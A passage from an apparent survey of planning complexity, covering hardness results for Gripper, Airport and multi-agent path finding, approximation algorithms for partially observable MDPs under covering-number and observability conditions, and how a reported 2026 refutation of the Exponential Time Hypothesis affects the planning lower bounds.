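Search can still be slow with such a heuristic. The search algorithm A* repeatedly explores the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the heuristic is always one action too low, A* must explore every state on every shortest plan before it can prove that a plan is optimal. In Gripper with 100 balls, a shortest plan can leave any even-sized set of balls in the second room after a trip, which gives about 2⁹⁹ such states. A* would have to explore them all unless it treats the balls as interchangeable, even though a few lines of code solve Gripper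 exactly.

### Moving many agents without collisions

In the Airport domain, aeroplanes must taxi to their destinations without coming too close to one another. Helmert proved that plan existence is PSPACE-complete even if all taxiways are two-way and form a planar graph. The reduction uses a puzzle in which tokens slide along the edges of a graph and no two may be on neighbouring vertices. Some of these puzzles need exponentially many moves, so plans may again be too long to print in polynomial time.

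Multi-agent path finding, which arises with warehouse robots, usually has a weaker rule that lets agents stand next to each other but not on the same vertex. This makes it much easier to decide whether a plan exists. For agents that move one at a time on a graph with n vertices, Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis showed in 1984 that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide this and, if a plan exists, find one of length O(n³).

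Finding a shortest plan is still hard. Ratner and Warmuth proved this for the n × n version of the 15-puzzle, where each tile is an agent and only one square is empty. They also described an algorithm whose plans use at most a constant times the minimum number of moves.

If agents can move simultaneously, a natural aim is for the last one to arrive as early as possible. Ma, Tovey and colleagues proved in 2016 that it is NP-hard to guarantee any factor below 4/3 for this objective. They turn a formula into a task that takes three steps if the formula is satisfiable and at least four if it is not. As with bin packing, the gap arises because the optimum is very small, so this construction does not rule out a better guarantee for tasks that take hundreds of steps.

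## Informative observations: additive approximation in near-polynomial time

In classical planning, the planner always knows the state. In the chain of processes that Lusena and colleagues built from 3SAT, every state produces the same observation, so the planner learns nothing from observing. Many real sensors narrow down the state without revealing it. When rewards stay within a fixed range, several conditions of this kind on the observations let an algorithm come within any chosen ε of the value in polynomial time or slightly more.

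### Few states behind each observation

*On the complexity of partially observed Markov decision processes* (Burago, De Rougemont and Slissenko, 1996) studies a planner that tries to reach a target in a graph with coloured vertices. The planner chooses an edge, may randomly end up on a different one, and sees only the colour of the vertex where it arrives. If all vertices have the same colour, it is NP-hard to find even a very weak approximation to the best strategy. If at most a fixed number q of vertices share a colour, finding the best strategy is still NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find a strategy whose probability of success is within a fixed additive error of the optimum.

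A small q helps because it keeps the number of rounded beliefs small. After each observation only q states are possible, so a belief consists of q probabilities. Rounding them to multiples of 1/N shifts at most q/(4N) of the probability between states. Since the value lies between 0 and 1, each rounding changes it by at most q/(4N), and the total error over H steps is at most Hq/(4N). For q = 3, 100 steps and an error of 0.1, N = 750 is enough. Each colour then has about 282,000 rounded beliefs, which a dynamic program can handle. For q = 20, with the same horizon and error, N has to be 5,000, and each colour has more than 10⁵³ rounded beliefs. The method runs in polynomial time for every fixed q, but the exponent grows with q.

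This does not contradict the hardness of approximating POMDPs in general, because in those proofs the number of states that share an observation grows with the formula. The fixed range of values also matters, because without it one could use the scaling argument to turn the approximation into an exact method for finite horizons.

### Covering the reachable beliefs

Limiting q is one way to keep the number of essentially different beliefs small. Hsu, Lee and Rong, in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (2007), measured this number directly. They define the distance between two beliefs b and b′ as

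‖b − b′‖ = Σ |b(s) − b′(s)|,

where the sum runs over all states. A δ-cover of a set of beliefs is a collection of points such that every belief in the set is less than δ away from one of them. The covering number is the size of the smallest δ-cover. The relevant set contains every belief that the planner can reach from its initial belief under any sequence of actions and observations.

Their algorithm searches the tree of possible futures one branch at a time. When it arrives at a belief within δ of one that it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses the stored value. With rewards of at most R in size and a discount factor β, the two values differ by at most δR/(1 − β). To keep the total error below ε, the algorithm sets

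δ = (1 − β)²ε/(2βR)

and stops at a depth beyond which the remaining rewards hardly matter. For β = 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, δ is about 0.00056 and the depth is 51. The running time is polynomial in the size of the POMDP and in its covering number at distance δ/2.

The motivating example is Tag, a test problem in which a robot hunts a moving target on a grid of 29 cells and sees the target only when they are in the same cell. Tag has 870 states, and its reachable beliefs span at least 860 dimensions. Even so, a *point-based* algorithm, which works with a sample of the reachable beliefs, found an approximate solution in less than a minute. Because the robot knows its own position, each belief involves only about 30 of the 870 states, and Hsu and colleagues bound the covering number by 30 · (30/δ)³⁰. For δ = 0.1 this is about 10⁷⁶, but the same calculation gives about 10³⁴²⁷ if the robot's position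 is hidden.

Even the smaller bound is far too large to explain a running time of less than a minute. The measure does have some experimental support, however. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that on several small benchmarks the covering number reflects a problem's difficulty far better than the number of states does.

More generally, if no belief gives positive probability to more than m of the n states, the covering number is at most of order n^m · (m/δ)^m. The coloured graphs have this property with m = q. Covering numbers can also be small when observations are rare. Suppose a robot crosses open terrain without using its sensors, and its moves are imprecise in the same way everywhere. Its belief then depends on how many times it has moved in each direction, but not on the order of the moves. The roughly 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 100 moves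 in four directions therefore lead to at most 176,851 different beliefs.

Hsu and colleagues prove that approximation is NP-hard even if the beliefs that an optimal policy visits have a small cover. Their proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether some round trip in a graph visits every vertex exactly once. In their POMDP, a searcher looks for a target hidden at a random vertex. The best policy is a single route, so it visits few beliefs. Its value is 1 if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle and at most 0 otherwise. An algorithm given a suitable cover of the beliefs along the best route could approximate the value in polynomial time, so the difficulty lies in finding those beliefs.

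### Sensors that make mistakes

A sensor that occasionally fails violates the condition on q. If it gives a random reading one time in a hundred, every state can produce every observation. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, use a condition that tolerates such noise. Let ω(b) be the distribution of the observation when the state has distribution b. A POMDP is *γ-observable*, for some γ > 0, if at every step

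‖ω(b) − ω(b′)‖ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖

for all distributions b and b′. In other words, beliefs that differ a lot must predict noticeably different observations.

If a sensor reports the true state with probability 1/2 and otherwise a state chosen uniformly at random, γ is 1/2, because the random reports contribute equally to ω(b) and ω(b′) and cancel in the difference. In the example of the robot with two doors, γ is 0 because the doors look the same. A sensor that identified the door correctly 60% of the time would raise γ to 0.2.

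The condition does not restrict the transitions. Earlier guarantees for planning with a short memory required the process to mix under every action, which roughly means that the influence of its past states fades over time. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, who introduced the observability condition in 2007, noted that a system's dynamics are often fixed, but an engineer may be able to add or improve sensors.

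Observability requires at least as many observations as states, and it fails if any two states always produce the same observation. With noise-free sensors, only fully observable MDPs satisfy it, so it does not cover the coloured graphs with q ≥ 2.

It is also not enough for every two states to produce different distributions of observations. Suppose there are four states and four observations:

| State | Observations, each with probability 1/2 |
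|---|---|
| A₁ | 1 or 2 |
| A₂ | 3 or 4 |
| B₁ | 1 or 3 |
| B₂ | 2 or 4 |

A planner that considers A₁ and A₂ equally likely expects all four observations equally often. The same holds for B₁ and B₂, so an observation does not help it distinguish type A from type B. Golowich and colleagues hide the clauses of a 3SAT formula in this way, with two states for each clause. The process must choose between the two again at every step, because otherwise repeated observations would reveal the clause. The value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − 1/m if it is not, where m is the number of clauses. For these POMDPs, no additive scheme can run in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε unless P = NP.

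### Why the starting belief stops mattering

Suppose two planners see the same actions and observations and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. One starts with the correct belief and the other considers all S states equally likely. Golowich and colleagues prove that if the POMDP is γ-observable, the expected distance between the two beliefs after t steps is at most

4S · (1 − cγ⁴)^t

for a small constant c, whatever the policy.

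Suppose an object is at one of 100 positions, and the sensor that is right half the time gives ten readings. Five name the true position, and the other five each name a different wrong one. Each reading multiplies the odds in favour of the position it names by 101. A planner that began with no idea where the object was now gives all the wrong positions together a probability of less than one in ten million, so its belief is almost the same as that of a planner that knew the position from the start.

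The general proof has to deal with states that change. Applying the same random transition to two beliefs never moves them further apart, so only the observations need attention. To measure how far apart the beliefs are, the simpler of two proofs uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(b, b′) = Σ b(s) · ln(b(s)/b′(s)).

A single observation may increase this divergence, but on average an observation reduces it by KL(ω(b), ω(b′)). By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence is at least half the squared distance, so with γ-observability the average reduction is at least

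(γ²/2) · ‖b − b′‖².

The guaranteed reduction may be tiny compared with the divergence. Suppose the correct belief gives 1% to a state and the other belief gives it 0.001%. The divergence is about 0.059, but the squared distance is 0.0004. For γ = 1/2, the guaranteed reduction is then less than a thousandth of the divergence. Even-Dar and colleagues had used this argument, which implies only that the error shrinks polynomially. At that rate, the planner would have to remember more than H steps to make the error small enough for planning over H steps.

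Golowich and colleagues therefore look at the square root of the divergence. They show that either the divergence varies a lot with the observation, or the distance is large enough for the guaranteed reduction to be substantial. Variation helps because it lowers the average square root. For example, if a divergence of 1 becomes 0 or 2 with equal probability, its average is still 1, but its average square root falls to about 0.71. As long as the divergence is at most 1, its expected square root shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step.

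The divergence still has a small chance of jumping to a large value. Allowing for this, the proof shows that a memory of order log²(1/ε)/γ² steps is enough for an error of ε, ignoring the dependence on S. A longer proof with a different divergence gives log(1/ε)/γ⁴, which is better in ε but worse in γ. The factor 1/γ² is unavoidable, because if there are two possible states, the state never changes, and the sensor is right with probability 1/2 + γ, the expected distance can't shrink faster than about e^(−16γ²t).

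### Planning with a short memory

The planning algorithm ignores the distant past because it hardly matters. For every step and every sequence of the last L actions and observations, it computes an approximate belief by starting from the uniform distribution L steps earlier. It then works backwards from the last step, as in value iteration, and stores the best action for each sequence. With two actions and ten observations, a window of five steps gives 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences, while a full history of 100 steps would give about 10¹³⁰.

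If rewards at each step lie between 0 and 1, a slightly wrong belief costs at most its distance from the correct one times the number of remaining steps. An expected distance of ε/(2H²) keeps the policy's total reward within ε of the optimum. The required window grows only with the logarithm of H²/ε, and the running time is about

H · (OA)^(C · log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

for A actions, O observations and some constant C. This is *quasi-polynomial* for fixed γ: the exponent grows, but only logarithmically. For an input of size 1,000, a running time of n^(log₂ n) means about 10³⁰ steps, whereas 2ⁿ means about 10³⁰¹.

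The constants in the proof are enormous. For 100 states, 100 steps, γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the exponential bound guarantees the required accuracy only for a window of about 320 trillion steps, and the bound with log² needs about 17 million. Both windows contain the entire 100-step history, so here the theorem gives no improvement over exhaustive search. Forgetting may actually be much faster, as in the example with 100 positions, and a short window may then work well, though without a proof.

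The result also differs from the one based on covering numbers. Golowich and colleagues give an example of a γ-observable POMDP in which every cover of the reachable beliefs has at least exponential size. The short windows represent the reachable beliefs well on average, and the beliefs they represent badly are too unlikely to affect the expected reward much. The result also implies that every γ-observable POMDP has a near-optimal policy with a description of quasi-polynomial size, which is not true of POMDPs in general unless the exponential hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes above EXP, collapses.

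The advantage disappears if the horizon H is exponential in the number of states, because the logarithm of H is then proportional to that number and the table becomes exponentially large. This is consistent with the EXP-hardness of approximating the long-run average reward in revealing POMDPs, where the planner sometimes learns the exact state.

The 2026 papers by Dobson and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, plan under other conditions of this kind.

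### A lower bound from the Exponential Time Hypothesis

To show that quasi-polynomial time is necessary, Golowich and colleagues turned a 3SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a γ-observable POMDP. As in the chain of unobservable MDPs described earlier, the process picks a random clause in each of many trials, and the planner earns 1 at the end only if its assignments satisfied every chosen clause. Here, though, the planner sets √(γn) variables at a time, and at every step the sensor reveals the whole state, including the clause, with probability γ and otherwise reports a random state.

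The value is again 1 if the formula is satisfiable. If it is unsatisfiable, the planner can still succeed in a trial by learning the clause early enough and choosing values that satisfy it. But if every report in a trial is random, the planner fails with probability at least 1/m. For 400 variables and γ = 1/4, it sets ten variables per step, so a trial takes 40 steps, and all 40 reports are random with probability 0.75⁴⁰, or about 0.00001. With 2n³ · e^(2√(γn)) trials, such failures are likely enough that the value is at most 1/2.

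Let K be the largest of the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. It is of order

n⁷ · e^(2√(γn)).

For constant γ, ln K is therefore roughly 2√(γn), so n is roughly (ln K)²/(4γ). A planning algorithm that takes K^(o(log K)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than log K, would solve 3SAT in time 2^(o(n)). The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) rules this out, so under ETH the quasi-polynomial running time was essentially the best possible, even for a fixed error of 1/10.

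### The refutation of ETH

ETH, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, states that 3SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026, mentioned earlier, needs only

2^(O(n · log log n/√(log n))),

up to a polynomial factor. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, and it works for clauses of any fixed length. The refutation therefore also disproves the strong version of ETH, which concerns longer clauses.

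The exponent is smaller than n by a factor that tends to 0 very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, log log n/√(log n) is 0.97 for n = 2²⁰, 0.5 for n = 2²⁵⁶ and 1/16 for n = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, and the algorithm's constant factor means that the benefit appears only at even larger n. Szeider calculated that the algorithm in the main text of OpenAI's paper does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The threshold of 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ given earlier is for the version in an appendix that achieves the stated bound. Even that number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store a formula with that many variables.

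OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker but still subexponential bound, and Szeider confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended result. According to Computational Complexity, O'Donnell and Kintali then wrote proofs, aiming for simplicity instead of the best bound. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Mazor and Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof a month later.

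### Planning lower bounds without ETH

A lower bound can still be true when the assumption behind its proof is false, as Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity. The NP-hardness and PSPACE-hardness results for POMDPs do not rely on ETH, so refuting it would not affect them. For γ-observable POMDPs, one can rework the argument of Golowich and colleagues under weaker assumptions.

A natural replacement for ETH is that 3SAT still needs time 2^(n^(1−o(1))), where o(1) tends to 0 as n grows. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because dividing n by √(log n) reduces it by less than any fixed power of n. For constant γ, n is proportional to (log K)² in the reduction. Planning would then need time

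2^((log K)^(2−o(1))) = K^((log K)^(1−o(1))),

which is still more than polynomial and almost matches the short-memory algorithm. The same substitution gives weaker bounds under weaker assumptions:

| Time that 3SAT needs | Time that planning needs for constant γ and an error of 1/10 |
|---|---|
| 2^(cn) (ETH, refuted) | K^(c′ · log K) |
| 2^(n^(1−o(1))) | K^((log K)^(1−o(1))) |
| 2^(n^(3/4)) | K^(c′ · √(log K)) |
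| 2^(√n) | no more than polynomial |

A polynomial-time planning algorithm for constant γ would thus solve 3SAT in time 2^(O(√n)), far faster than any of the new algorithms. But P ≠ NP alone does not rule this out, since 2^(√n) grows faster than any polynomial.

The refutation does weaken the bound for the POMDPs in the reduction. One can recover the formula from such a POMDP and run the new 3SAT algorithm, which takes K^(o(log K)) steps for constant γ. This works only for POMDPs that encode formulas in this way, so it does not speed up planning for γ-observable POMDPs in general.

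When γ may shrink as the input grows, the same reduction yields a lower bound that assumes only P ≠ NP. With γ = 1/n, the planner sets one variable per step, and all n reports in a trial are random with probability close to 1/e, so polynomially many trials are enough and K is of order n⁷. The value is 1 for satisfiable formulas and at most 1/2 for unsatisfiable ones. Therefore, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the value of γ-observable POMDPs within 1/10 in time polynomial in both K and 1/γ.
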